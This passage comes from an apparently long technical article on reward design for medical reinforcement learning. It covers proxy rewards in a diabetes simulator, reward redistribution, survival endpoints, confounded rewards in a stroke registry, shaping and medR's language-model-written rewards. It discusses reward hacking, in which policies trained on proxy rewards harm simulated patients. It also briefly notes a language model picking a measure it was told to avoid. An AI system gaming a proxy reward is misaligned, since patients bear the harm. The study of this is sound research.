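The algorithm scores the harmful treatment one point higher. It counts every injury but divides the penalty for them equally between treated and untreated patients.

The mistake arises because the state doesn't show who received the treatment, so this is not a Markov decision process. Adding the total dose so far to the state would fix this example. Comparing whole hospital stays would also work, since treated patients end up one point lower on average, but these comparisons get very noisy when each stay contains many decisions. Some researchers instead redistribute the late reward over the earlier steps that seem to have produced it.

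Eckardt and colleagues think most problems in clinical oncology break the Markov assumption in this way, because neither the algorithm nor the doctor has all the relevant information. It is hard to say how often this reverses a recommendation in practice without knowing the true cause of each harm.

### Experiments with a glucose simulator

In a simulator, researchers can deliberately leave something out of the reward and measure the resulting harm. They train a policy on a *proxy reward*, which stands in for what the designer wants, and score it on a *true reward* that they did not use in training. Two groups have done this in the same type 1 diabetes simulator with opposite proxies.

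*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studies a policy that chose an insulin dose every five minutes, using the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses. The proxy reward was a standard measure of health risk, which left out money. The true reward was based on the patient's expected bill, at $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit after a hypoglycaemic episode. Larger neural networks achieved lower risk than smaller ones, but they used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall.

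At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. A policy that used an extra 10 units a day would have to prevent nearly one visit a year to break even. Many people would pay for lower risk, so it is debatable whether this result counts as a harm. Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient who could not afford the safer plan.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, swapped the roles. Their true reward was health risk, and their proxy favoured saving money on insulin. They started from a base policy that imitated a conventional insulin controller, and confirmed that under this policy the proxy and the true reward were correlated. They then trained new policies in several ways. These are the median true rewards over five training runs, in thousands, where a number closer to zero means less risk:

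| Policy | True reward |
| --- | --- |
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual doses (best version) | −73.4 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual combinations of patient state and dose (best version) | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone made the health score about eight times worse than the starting policy's. The discount factor was 0.99 throughout, which at five-minute steps leaves a consequence 24 hours away with less than 6% of its weight. The policy trained on the true reward did best of all despite this discounting, so the main cause of the worse score was what the proxy left out.

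The prices may explain why the damage was so large. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which uses the same kind of simulator, describes the glucose proxy as counting only the patient's expected costs. If those costs are the ones Pan and colleagues used, the only medical event with a price is an emergency visit for *low* glucose. Giving too little insulin then saves money on both the drug and the visits. The patient's glucose stays high, and the proxy does not count the damage this does to the eyes and kidneys over the years.

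A penalty for unusual doses can also fail to prevent harm that builds up gradually. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so every dose looks normal. Over the 288 steps in a day, the small shortfalls add up until glucose is far outside the healthy range. A reviewer who checked the doses one at a time would probably approve them all.

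The more successful penalty applies to where the patient ends up as well as to the dose. The training objective is

$$J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}$$

where $J(\pi, \tilde{R})$ is the policy's expected return on the proxy. The $\chi^2$ term measures how far the policy's mix of patient states and doses, $\mu_\pi$, departs from the base policy's mix, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best version closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward.

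That result depended on choosing the right $\lambda$, which Laidlaw and colleagues did by looking at the true reward. Four of the seven strengths they tried for this penalty gave a worse health score than the base policy. A hospital that could not measure the late harm could not choose $\lambda$ this way. Staying close to the base policy also preserves any late harm that current practice already causes.

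Both experiments used simulated patients, and the researchers chose the proxies in order to study failure. Laidlaw and colleagues also adjusted their training settings to make sure the unpenalised policies would go wrong. So the results show that a plausible reward can do severe damage, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies across glucose control, traffic, pandemic policy and a video game, and four of them did not lower the true reward.

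Another way to repair a proxy reward is to ask people to judge the behaviour it produces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) collects judgements on pairs of trajectories, one from the policy trained on the proxy and one from a trusted policy, and uses them to learn a correction to add to the reward. On the benchmarks from Pan and colleagues, this matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer judgements. However, the judgements came from a formula that used the true reward, not from people. A doctor who compares two days of glucose readings can spot a dangerous low at 2 am, but cannot tell from them how either policy would affect the patient's eyes in ten years.

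## Does rewarding the late outcome itself solve the problem?

If a harm appears only after the period the reward covers, a designer could give a single terminal reward based on a later outcome, such as whether the patient is living independently after a year. The AI Clinician used a terminal reward based on 90-day survival.

Rewarding the late outcome itself has a big advantage over rewarding the surrogates in the four trials described earlier. In CAST, a reward for being alive after ten months would have favoured the placebo even if nobody could explain the extra deaths. Riachi and colleagues also consider survival rewards simpler and less prone to misspecification than rewards based on organ-failure scores, but survival rewards are difficult to learn from.

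### One number per patient

Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, accepts that a terminal reward makes sense as a clinical goal. But an algorithm needs data from many more patients to learn from a terminal reward, and clinical systems have only a fixed set of records.

The AI Clinician had one outcome per admission, which gave it 17,083 outcomes to learn from, fewer than its 18,750 combinations of state and treatment. Each outcome is also very noisy, because some patients would survive almost any treatment and others would die despite the best care. Xu and colleagues warn of "superstitious learning", in which the algorithm reinforces a treatment that merely happened to precede a recovery. Even a randomised trial would need about 7,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 25% to 23%. A policy involves hundreds of such comparisons,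 all made without randomisation.

Delay makes learning harder still, in a way that depends on the algorithm. Monte Carlo methods average the complete returns that followed each action. These averages are right in the long run, but they are affected by chance events after the action. Temporal-difference methods, which rely on the estimated value of the next state, pass information about the final reward back only gradually. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, all estimates start at zero, and the algorithm works forwards through an 18-step record. The first pass changes only the estimate for the last decision, by a tenth of the reward. The second pass also changes the estimate for the decision before it, by a hundredth of the reward. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct this bias grows exponentially with the delay.

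Adding a small intermediate reward may help. *DeepEN* (2025) trained tube-feeding policies on the records of 11,378 intensive-care patients, varying the typical total of the intermediate rewards from zero to half the size of the terminal reward. The estimated reduction in mortality was greatest when that total was a fifth of the terminal reward. Larger totals increasingly shifted the policy away from maximizing survival.

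### Sharing out the late reward

RUDDER, the method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose, keeps the late reward but moves it to the steps that seem to have caused it:

1. Collect complete episodes and note the total return of each, $G$.
2. Train a network to predict $G$ after every step, from everything that has happened so far. Call its prediction after step $t$ $\hat{g}_t$.
3. Give each step the change in the prediction, $\hat{g}_t - \hat{g}_{t-1}$, as its new reward.
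4. At the end of the episode, at step $T$, add $G - \hat{g}_T$ to make up for whatever the network got wrong.

If the predictions start from zero, the changes and the final correction always add up to $G$. Each policy therefore keeps its expected return, and the best policy stays the best. If the predictions are also exact, the expected reward still to come is zero after every step. The algorithm can then compare treatments just by averaging the new reward that comes right after each one.

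Take the toy treatment from the previous section, with its gain of 1 point now and 20% chance of losing 10 later. The usual algorithm rated it above the safe alternative. A network that remembers who received it predicts a return of −1 for those patients and 0 for the others. Half the patients received it, so the prediction before the choice is −0.5 for everyone:

| Patient | Prediction before the choice | New reward for the choice | Correction at the end | Total |
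| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treated, later injured | −0.5 | −0.5 | −8 | −9 |
| Treated, not injured | −0.5 | −0.5 | +2 | +1 |
| Safe alternative | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The harmful treatment now correctly scores one point below the safe one straight away. The corrections of −8 and +2 average to zero across the treated patients, so they don't affect the comparison.

The network needs a memory for this to work, so RUDDER uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which keeps a running summary of the sequence it reads. But if the last entry in the record shows gangrene, the network could predict the bad outcome from that entry alone, without using the dose that caused it. RUDDER prevents this by feeding the network the differences between successive steps, so that the last step doesn't repeat everything that came before.

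In one test task, the program can run away from a time bomb, which brings a small reward at every step, or first go and defuse it, which brings a small penalty at every step but a 50% chance of earning 1,000 points at the end. RUDDER learned to defuse the bomb faster than the other methods at every delay tested. Its advantage was smaller on 52 Atari video games, where it had the higher final score on 29 and a standard method did on 23. Its clearest gains were in games with long delays.

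In all these tests, the program could repeat an action and observe what followed. That isn't possible with hospital records, where high doses tend to go with severe illness. A network trained on them may well predict a worse outcome just after a dose increase, and RUDDER would then attribute the effect of the illness to the dose. Each patient's total reward would still be correct, but dividing it among the actions adds no information about what would have happened on a lower dose.

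Arjona-Medina and colleagues themselves warn that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards, and that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) makes the idea practical for longer episodes by training on small batches to find rewards for each step that add up to the return, but it doesn't correct for biased records. Having a language model divide the reward doesn't help either. When Xu and colleagues asked one to share out 15 points of credit or blame among the decisive steps, the model had access to how each stay had ended and tended to assign unfounded credit or blame throughout the record.

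Riachi and colleagues describe a related clinical design from 2018. A regression model predicts each patient's risk of death from their current measurements, and the reward penalises any step after which that risk rises. The predicted risk assumes that doctors will keep treating the patient as usual, so it may be wrong under a new policy.

### Which date should count?

A designer who rewards the late outcome also has to choose when to measure it. For the outcome rewards they used as comparisons in *medR*, Xu and colleagues counted deaths in intensive care instead of deaths within 90 days, because they think a policy should be judged only on what it can control. They argue that a policy penalised for a death 60 days after discharge may wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging patients is bad, and become too conservative.

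A policy could learn to avoid discharging patients from intensive care if the reward penalised late deaths only among patients who had left. But if the designer follows everyone to the same day after admission, keeping a dying patient in intensive care does not avoid the penalty. The policy would then learn to avoid discharge only if discharged patients died more often than similar patients who stayed, or appeared to in the records. The systems that Xu and colleagues trained choose fluid and vasopressor doses, ventilator settings and dialysis intensity, but they don't decide on discharge.

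Noise is a better reason for an early date, since later deaths may have other causes. *Causes of death and determinants of outcome in critically ill patients* reports that cancer was the most common cause of death among people who left intensive care but died before leaving hospital. *Understanding Long-Term Outcomes Following Sepsis* reports that, across 43 studies, 16.1% of sepsis survivors died in the year after discharge, but it is unclear how many of those deaths sepsis caused. Age and earlier illness also predicted them. Two later studies that adjusted for such differences did find that sepsis itself raised the risk.

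On the other hand, a reward that counts only deaths in intensive care leaves out the harms that a late reward is meant to include. Taori, Ho and colleagues (2009), in *Landmark survival as an end-point for trials in critically ill patients*, followed 111 Australian patients with sepsis. Of these, 24 died in intensive care and 37 had died by day 90, so such a reward would have counted 13 patients who later died as successes. Of the deaths within six months, 70% had occurred by day 28 and 93% by day 90. Among 176 trauma patients, 18 of the 19 deaths had occurred by day 28, so the best date for measuring survival depends on the condition.

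Taori and colleagues suggest following patients for as long as the severity of the acute illness strongly predicts who dies, and stopping before age and other diseases become the main predictors. In their small group of patients, severity still predicted deaths from sepsis at day 90.

The 6S trial shows how much the date can matter. It randomly assigned about 800 people with severe sepsis to a starch solution or to Ringer's acetate, a salt solution. The Bottom Line's *6S*, a review of the trial, gives the results up to day 90, and Perner, Haase and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term outcomes in patients with severe sepsis randomised to resuscitation*, give the later ones:

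| Time | Deaths with starch | Deaths with Ringer's acetate | Difference (percentage points) | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 days | 39% | 36% | 2.7 | 0.43 |
| 90 days | 51% | 43% | 7.5 | 0.03 |
| 6 months | 53.3% | 47.5% | 5.8 | 0.10 |
| 1 year | 56.0% | 51.5% | 4.5 | 0.20 |

(The 90-day figures also include patients who still needed dialysis, but there was only one in each group.)

A reward at day 28 would barely distinguish the two fluids, and by one year the difference had shrunk again. The extra deaths in NICE-SUGAR also became clear only between day 28 and day 90. However, the 6S result is fragile. According to The Bottom Line, different outcomes for two patients would have removed its statistical significance, and an analysis of how long patients survived found no significant difference.

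Designers often can't reward an outcome measured at a late date because nobody collected the data. *What outcomes should be evaluated in critically ill patients?* cites a review in which only 17.8% of 73 critical-care trials followed patients for more than 30 days. Longer follow-up also risks losing track of more patients.

Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, tested what a later outcome adds. They used 47,144 intensive-care stays to train two policies that set hourly doses of opioids, the sedative propofol and two other types of drug. One policy lost points only for pain. The other also lost points if the patient died during the stay or within 30 days of discharge. For a stay of $T$ hours, the reward at hour $t$ was

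$$r_t = -w_p \cdot \frac{1}{T} \cdot \frac{\text{pain}_t}{\text{pain}_{\max}} - w_m \cdot \mathbf{1}[t = T-1] \cdot m$$

where $m$ is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[t = T-1]$ applies the death penalty only in the last hour. The weight $w_m$ was zero for the pain-only policy and ten times $w_p$ for the joint one. Before discounting, a death therefore cost ten times as much as the worst possible pain for the whole stay.

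Romero-Hernández and Camara then measured how closely the doctors' doses had matched each policy's recommendations. Patients whose doses more closely matched the pain-only policy were slightly more likely to die (a rank correlation of +0.119), while those whose doses more closely matched the joint policy were less likely to die (−0.316). Patients whose doses more closely matched either policy tended to have less pain. The policies differed most for patients with many long-term illnesses, for whom the pain-only policy recommended more opioids and less propofol, and the joint policy recommended fewer opioids and more propofol.

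These results are consistent with the case for rewarding a later outcome, but they don't show that the joint policy would save lives. Doctors often give dying patients large doses of opioids for comfort. A policy that avoids large doses will disagree with doctors about those patients, so patients whose treatment matched the policy would survive more often even if the drugs had no effect on who died. Romero-Hernández and Camara describe their findings as preliminary associations and list doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment among the possible sources of distortion.

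### A stroke registry study

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied this kind of distortion in 44,894 people admitted to 20 Korean hospitals with an ischaemic stroke, the type caused by a blocked artery. The system chose twice, in the acute phase and at discharge, among six drug strategies for preventing clots, some of which included a cholesterol-lowering statin. The main outcome was the modified Rankin Scale three months later, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead).

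The study covered five families of algorithms and 14 rewards, but not every combination. An initial screen gave all five families the same reward and found no evidence that any of them improved on the doctors. Rhee then compared rewards using one of the families, conservative Q-learning, which keeps its value estimates low for treatments that the records don't support. Fitted Q-evaluation, the regression method described earlier, estimated how much better the learned policy was than the doctors.

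The standard terminal reward was minus the Rankin score divided by 6, with 0.3 subtracted for a death and 0.1 added for a score of 0 or 1. Another version also subtracted 0.2 if the patient's stroke severity score worsened by at least four points within 72 hours. These were the main results:

| Reward based on | Estimated improvement | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
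| Disability at three months and early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, prognosis removed | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability at three months and early deterioration, prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, prognosis removed | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

One point on the Rankin scale corresponds to 0.167, so even the largest of these improvements is less than a tenth of a point. The one-year results come from the 35,744 patients who had a year of follow-up. The apparent improvement was nearly twice as large at one year, but removing the effect of prognosis eliminated it.

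The estimate of +0.0101 would have passed a common check for confounding, the E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be related to both treatment and outcome to fully account for a result. The E-value here was about 18, which is very high, although Rhee's conversion to that scale is approximate.

### Taking prognosis out of the reward

To remove prognosis, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's Rankin score from 743 baseline features that excluded the drugs under study. The model explained 70% of the variation in the scores. The new terminal reward, called a *residualised* reward, was

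$$r_T = -\frac{\text{mRS} - \hat{f}(x_0)}{6}$$

where mRS is the actual Rankin score and $\hat{f}(x_0)$ is the predicted one. Suppose the model predicts a score of 4 for one patient, who ends up at 3, and a score of 1 for another, who ends up at 2. The standard reward is worse for the first patient (−0.50 against −0.33), even though that patient did better than expected. The residualised reward is +0.17 for the first and −0.17 for the second.

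Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*. Severity at admission influences both the drugs that doctors choose and how disabled the patient is later, so a reward based on disability reflects severity as well as any effect of the drugs. For example, doctors might give drug A to people with mild strokes, who end up at 1 on the scale, and drug B to people with severe strokes, who end up at 3, even though neither drug has any effect. If the algorithm doesn't fully adjust for severity, giving everyone drug A looks like a big improvement. With the residualised reward, both groups score about zero, because their outcomes match their prognosis.

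A 2×2 experiment removed prognosis from the disability score and the early-deterioration penalty separately:

| | Early deterioration as recorded | Early deterioration, prognosis removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disability as recorded | +0.0101 | about +0.006 |
| Disability, prognosis removed | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

(Rhee doesn't report the figure of about +0.006, but it follows from the reported average effects.)

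Removing prognosis from the disability score, while leaving the early penalty as recorded, lowers the estimate by 0.0167. Rhee emphasises that this is 218.6% of the overall fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025. But the percentage depends on the order of the changes. If prognosis is removed from the early penalty first, removing it from the disability score lowers the estimate by only about 0.0035, just under half of the overall fall.

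The fall in the estimate is also puzzling. The prediction $\hat{f}(x_0)$ depends only on the patient's baseline features, so subtracting it changes the return of the learned policy and of the doctors by the same amount. An exact evaluation of the same policy would find the same difference as before. The fall must have another cause, such as errors in the estimates or changes in the policy when Rhee retrained it. The residualised reward also dropped the extra terms for death and good recovery. The prognosis model used 743 features, while the policy's state had only 421. If those extra features are responsible, the problem is ordinary confounding, and a fuller state could fix it without changing the reward.

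Whatever the cause, the apparent improvement was not robust. Rhee also trained separate outcome models for patients who had received a statin and those who had not. The apparent benefit of statins shrank by 75% once differences in prognosis were removed, and by 90% among patients for whom either choice was plausible. A direct analysis of second ischaemic strokes showed no significant reduction for any of the treatments compared.

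The policy may still have had some benefit, because Rhee estimates that removing prognosis could also remove up to 27% of a true treatment effect. The 95% confidence interval for the final three-month estimate (−0.0024 to +0.0075) still includes the original +0.0069. The one-year result is clearer, because its interval ends at +0.0040, well below the original +0.0133. These intervals and p-values come from repeated splits of the same patients, so they probably overstate the precision.

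The study provides little evidence about assigning credit over a long treatment, because the system was learning something close to a single decision. The study had two steps, and 98.3% of the recorded features were practically unchanged between them. Of the seven that did change, six only recorded the choice of drugs, and the seventh was a severity score at 24 hours that was missing from about 80% of records.

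Rhee, who works for a medical AI company, notes that doctors at these specialist hospitals already followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. The study also excluded about 4,900 patients who had no three-month score, and their strokes had been more severe on average. The Rankin scale is also a crude measure of drugs meant mainly to prevent another stroke, because a patient disabled by the original stroke can get the same score as one disabled by a brain haemorrhage that the drugs caused.

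## Can an early measurement stand in for the late harm?

A reward based on the late outcome gives the algorithm only one noisy number per patient, so designers look for early measurements that could stand in for that outcome. Some write intermediate rewards by hand from organ-failure scores or lactate. Others add a reward term that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. A newer approach uses records of past patients to predict the late outcome and uses that prediction as the reward.

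### Organ-failure scores and lactate

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, wrote an intermediate reward that sepsis researchers still copy. For each four-hour step it is

$$r_t = -0.025\,\mathbf{1}[\text{SOFA}_{t+1} = \text{SOFA}_t > 0] - 0.125\,(\text{SOFA}_{t+1} - \text{SOFA}_t) - 2\tanh(\text{lactate}_{t+1} - \text{lactate}_t)$$

The 2026 sepsis reward described in the first section uses this formula, with the same 15 points for survival and −15 for death at the end. The sepsis reward in *medDreamer* (2025) has the same form.

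Tanh levels off at 1 and −1, which caps the lactate term but also makes the total reward for a given change depend on how fast it happens. If lactate falls from 10 to 2 mmol/L in one step, the reward is 2 points. If it falls by 1 in each of eight steps, the total is 12.2 points, nearly as much as the reward for survival. A policy could even gain reward when a patient relapses. Four falls of 1 add 6.1 points and a sudden rise of 4 subtracts only 2, so the return is 4.1 points higher even though lactate is back where it started. Most four-hour changes are much smaller, and tanh is nearly linear for small changes, so the problem mainly concerns patients whose lactate swings widely.

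SOFA covers six organ systems (lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), so lost fingers, weak muscles and poor memory have no direct effect on it. The records stopped 48 hours after the onset of sepsis, so if a patient's kidneys recovered by then and failed again three months later, the reward would count only the recovery. The size of the score also hardly affects the reward, since a patient whose score stays at 20 loses the same 0.025 points per step as one whose score stays at 1.

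SOFA also depends partly on the treatment. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its circulation component is scored by the dose of vasopressor. In the original scoring, low blood pressure without drugs counts as 1 point, and even a small dose of noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, counts as 3. Starting the drug therefore lowers the reward by 0.25, even if it restores the patient's blood pressure. This may have contributed to the tendency, described earlier, of Raghu's policies to undertreat the sickest patients. The penalty also happens to discourage a drug that can cause people to lose fingers, but it doesn't grow with time on the drug, as that risk does. Stopping the drug returns the 0.25, so two days on it are penalized no more than four hours.

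*TECM* (2025), a project on heparin for surgical sepsis, is one of several attempts to improve these rewards. It smooths out the steps in SOFA. In the ordinary score, a trivial drop in platelet count from 102 to 99 raises the platelet points from 1 to 2, while a much larger drop from 149 to 102 leaves them at 1. Smoothing fixes that, but the score still measures the same six organ systems over the same few days.

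Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, acknowledge that rewards based on SOFA, blood pressure and lactate reflect short-term effects that may not correlate with mortality. They used a decision tree to find the measurements most closely related to death, and added the top two, blood oxygen and clotting time, to the reward. This makes the reward a better predictor of which patients will die. But this link doesn't show that raising a patient's oxygen will save them. In the ARDS Network trial, more patients died on the ventilator setting that gave better oxygenation.

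The weighting of early measurements against later outcomes matters as well as the choice of measurements. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, trained 69,120 models to choose ventilator settings, using records of 1,118 intensive-care admissions for covid-19. The intermediate reward covered oxygenation and the removal of carbon dioxide, and the terminal reward covered death, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital. They tried six weightings of the two parts, from 0.25 to 8. The models gave 138,240 policies, with and without a limit on sudden changes in settings. Of these, 17,182 scored well on the reward that had trained them, but 44% of those did poorly when scored under the other weightings. The researchers had wanted to reward quality of life, but they had too little data from after discharge and used length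 of stay in intensive care instead.

### Shaping without changing the best policy

An early program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle earned a reward for moving towards its goal but lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. The lactate formula has the same fault, because a patient's lactate can change and then return to its starting level with a net gain in reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Give every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and let the score be zero once the episode has ended. Then add to each step's ordinary reward the shaping term

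$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The theorem states that the best policy with this extra reward is also the best policy without it, for any choice of $\Phi$.

The proof takes a few lines. From step $t$ to the end of the episode at step $T$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+k+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+k})\big] = \gamma^{T-t}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_t) = -\Phi(s_t)$$

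Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The final potential, $\Phi(s_T)$, is zero. If $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$, shaping changes it to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. This lowers the expected return of every action available in that state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward could change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about how the environment behaves.

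Shaping still helps because it gives the algorithm a good first guess. In simple Q-learning, it has exactly the same effect as starting the value estimates at $\Phi$ instead of zero. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that if $\Phi$ equals the true value of every state, the shaped value is zero everywhere. The algorithm can then judge a treatment by the next reward, without waiting for the end of the stay. Riachi and colleagues suggest using an estimate of the patient's risk of death as $\Phi$.

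But the theorem also rules out using shaping to add a missing harm. Suppose the base reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, and the designer sets $\Phi$ to −50 whenever the patient's fingers have lost their blood supply. With no discounting, the shaping term subtracts 50 points when the blood supply fails. If the blood supply is never restored, the term adds the 50 points back at the end of the episode, when the potential goes back to zero, so the return is the same as if the patient hadn't lost their fingers.

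An ordinary penalty is not cancelled out later. If the designer subtracts 50 points when the blood supply fails, and this happens to 3.6% of treated patients (the higher of the two rates given earlier), the penalty averages 1.8 points per treated patient. The policy will then withhold the drug unless it lowers mortality by at least 0.9 percentage points. That might be sensible if most patients whose blood supply fails go on to lose fingers. But if most recover fully, the penalty makes the policy too cautious, and some patients die whom the drug would have saved.

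A penalty for bad test results can also lead a policy to order fewer tests. Riachi and colleagues describe a system that chooses both tests and treatments. If bad results lower its reward, it may stop suggesting blood tests because they could show that an infection is getting worse.

### What medR rewards

In *medR*, Xu and colleagues keep the form of the shaping term but drop the survival reward that it was meant to accompany. The reward for each hour is

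$$R_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}, t+1) - \Phi(s_t, t) - \lambda\,C(a_t)$$

Here $\Phi$ is a health score that rises as readings such as heart rate and lactate approach a healthy range. It gives less weight to readings that are hours old, and shrinks as the stay goes on. $C(a_t)$ is a cost that grows with the doses given, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. There is no base reward whose best policy the theorem could preserve, and the health score does not go to zero at the end. Adding up the whole episode gives

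$$G = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T, T) - \Phi(s_0, 0) - \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,C(a_t)$$

The policy can't change the starting score, so it maximises the final recorded physiology score minus the treatment penalty. A harm after discharge counts only to the extent that the last readings predict it. The treatment penalty may prevent some late harms by discouraging high doses, but it is the same whether or not the patient is injured.

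Xu and colleagues present the cancellation as an advantage, because a policy cannot collect points by keeping a patient stable for days without improvement. In their sample reward function for sepsis, much depends on the details. The health score has a maximum of 1 and its weight halves every 48 hours, while the discount factor is 0.99 per hour. The records cover up to 72 hours, so perfect readings at the end are worth $0.99^{72} \times 0.5^{1.5}$, or about 0.17, at the start. A single hour on the highest vasopressor dose subtracts 0.25. Three hours on the lowest dose subtract about 0.19, which is more than a perfect recovery by hour 72 could add.

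The sample function also has no term for death. Before treatment penalties, a patient who died at hour 24 with a last health score of 0.4 would contribute 0.22 to the return, compared with 0.17 for a patient who survived to hour 72 with perfect readings. Xu and colleagues used training algorithms that stay close to doctors' past decisions, which limits how far a policy can exploit this omission. They report that medR's policies gave lower doses than those trained on hand-made rewards.

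A language model writes the reward functions. It first receives statistics on each measurement, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death and with treatment. The model selects the most important measurements in repeated runs, a majority vote across the runs determines the list, and clinicians check it. The model is instructed to leave out direct proxies for treatment, but it chose SOFA for all three tasks, even though part of the SOFA score normally depends on the dose of vasopressors, which are a treatment.

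The model then writes 20 candidate functions, which a program scores on the doctors' records in three ways:

- *Survival*: how well the total reward correlates with survival and with a SOFA score that stays near its starting level.
- *Confidence*: how far the reward favours patients with recent measurements.
- *Competence*: how well the reward correlates with physiological improvement after subtracting a charge for the dose.

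The program discards any candidate that another one matches or beats on all three scores, then picks the remaining candidate closest to the best possible result. Death therefore affects which reward function is chosen, but it is not part of the reward function that trains the policy. The survival score also covers only the intensive-care record.

Xu and colleagues tested medR on fluids and vasopressors for 7,501 patients with sepsis, ventilator settings for 2,168 patients and dialysis intensity for 857. These are the estimated returns, where closer to zero is better:

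| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| Trained on survival or death | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 |
| Trained on changes in physiology | −13.12 | −24.97 | −38.97 |
| Trained on both | −17.73 | −24.30 | −35.57 |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.37 | −18.96 | −34.73 |

Xu and colleagues describe the medR results as 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% better than the doctors'. These are off-policy estimates from weighted importance sampling, and no patients received the treatments. The returns come from another reward function, written by a different language model, DeepSeek-R1, and don't measure deaths.

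Every policy in the table scores higher than the doctors on every task, which suggests that the scoring function doesn't match the doctors' view of good care. Comparing the rewards with each other is more informative. For ventilation, medR clearly outperforms the hand-made rewards. For sepsis, its 95% interval overlaps with that of the reward based on physiology alone. For dialysis, the intervals are so wide (−52.7 to −16.5 for medR) that the rewards are indistinguishable.

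### Predicting the late outcome

If the last reading matters only as a predictor, a designer might do better to model the prediction directly. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *The Surrogate Index* for economic policies, whose effects on earnings can take decades to appear.

The method needs two sets of data. The first is an experiment that records who received the treatment $W$ and several early measurements $S$, but ended too soon to observe the late outcome $Y$. The second is a set of older records with both $S$ and $Y$. The surrogate index is the late outcome that the older records predict for someone with early measurements $s$ and background characteristics $x$:

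$$\mu(s, x) = E[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$$

In a randomised experiment, the estimated effect on the late outcome is the difference in the average index between the two groups:

$$\tau = E[\mu(S, X) \mid W = 1] - E[\mu(S, X) \mid W = 0]$$

This equals the true effect under three assumptions. The treatment must be randomly assigned, or at least unrelated to prognosis once the analysis adjusts for $X$. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measurements, which is the Prentice criterion from earlier with background characteristics added. And patients with the same early measurements must have the same average late outcome in the experiment as in the older records, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Nobody can test these assumptions with the two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

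Here is an invented medical example. A hospital wants to know whether a new antibiotic will put more people on dialysis within a year. In its older records, the risk of dialysis is

$$\mu = 0.02 + 0.08c + 0.10u$$

where $c$ is the rise in creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) by day 3, in mg/dl, and $u$ is 1 if the patient is producing little urine and 0 otherwise. In a short trial, the new antibiotic increases the average creatinine rise by 0.5 but cuts the share of patients with low urine output from 30% to 20%. The estimated effect is

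$$0.08 \times 0.5 - 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.03$$

or three more people on dialysis for every 100 treated. A doctor who looked only at urine output would have thought the new drug was safer. A designer could now use $-100\mu$ as a reward on day 3, and the antibiotic would lose 3 points per patient on average, a year before the hospital could count the dialysis cases.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them with data from three others. Estimates based on the first six quarters of employment data came close to the true average effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the real long-term outcome. The surrogate index can be more precise than the real outcome because it averages out unpredictable events after the early measurements. They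 suggest building a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

That precision would also be useful in reinforcement learning. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) describes a system based on HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to be active. The system predicts its reward from the user's short-term response and engagement with the app, then learns from the prediction, which varies less than the raw reward. The next section describes how such apps penalize the burden of too many messages.

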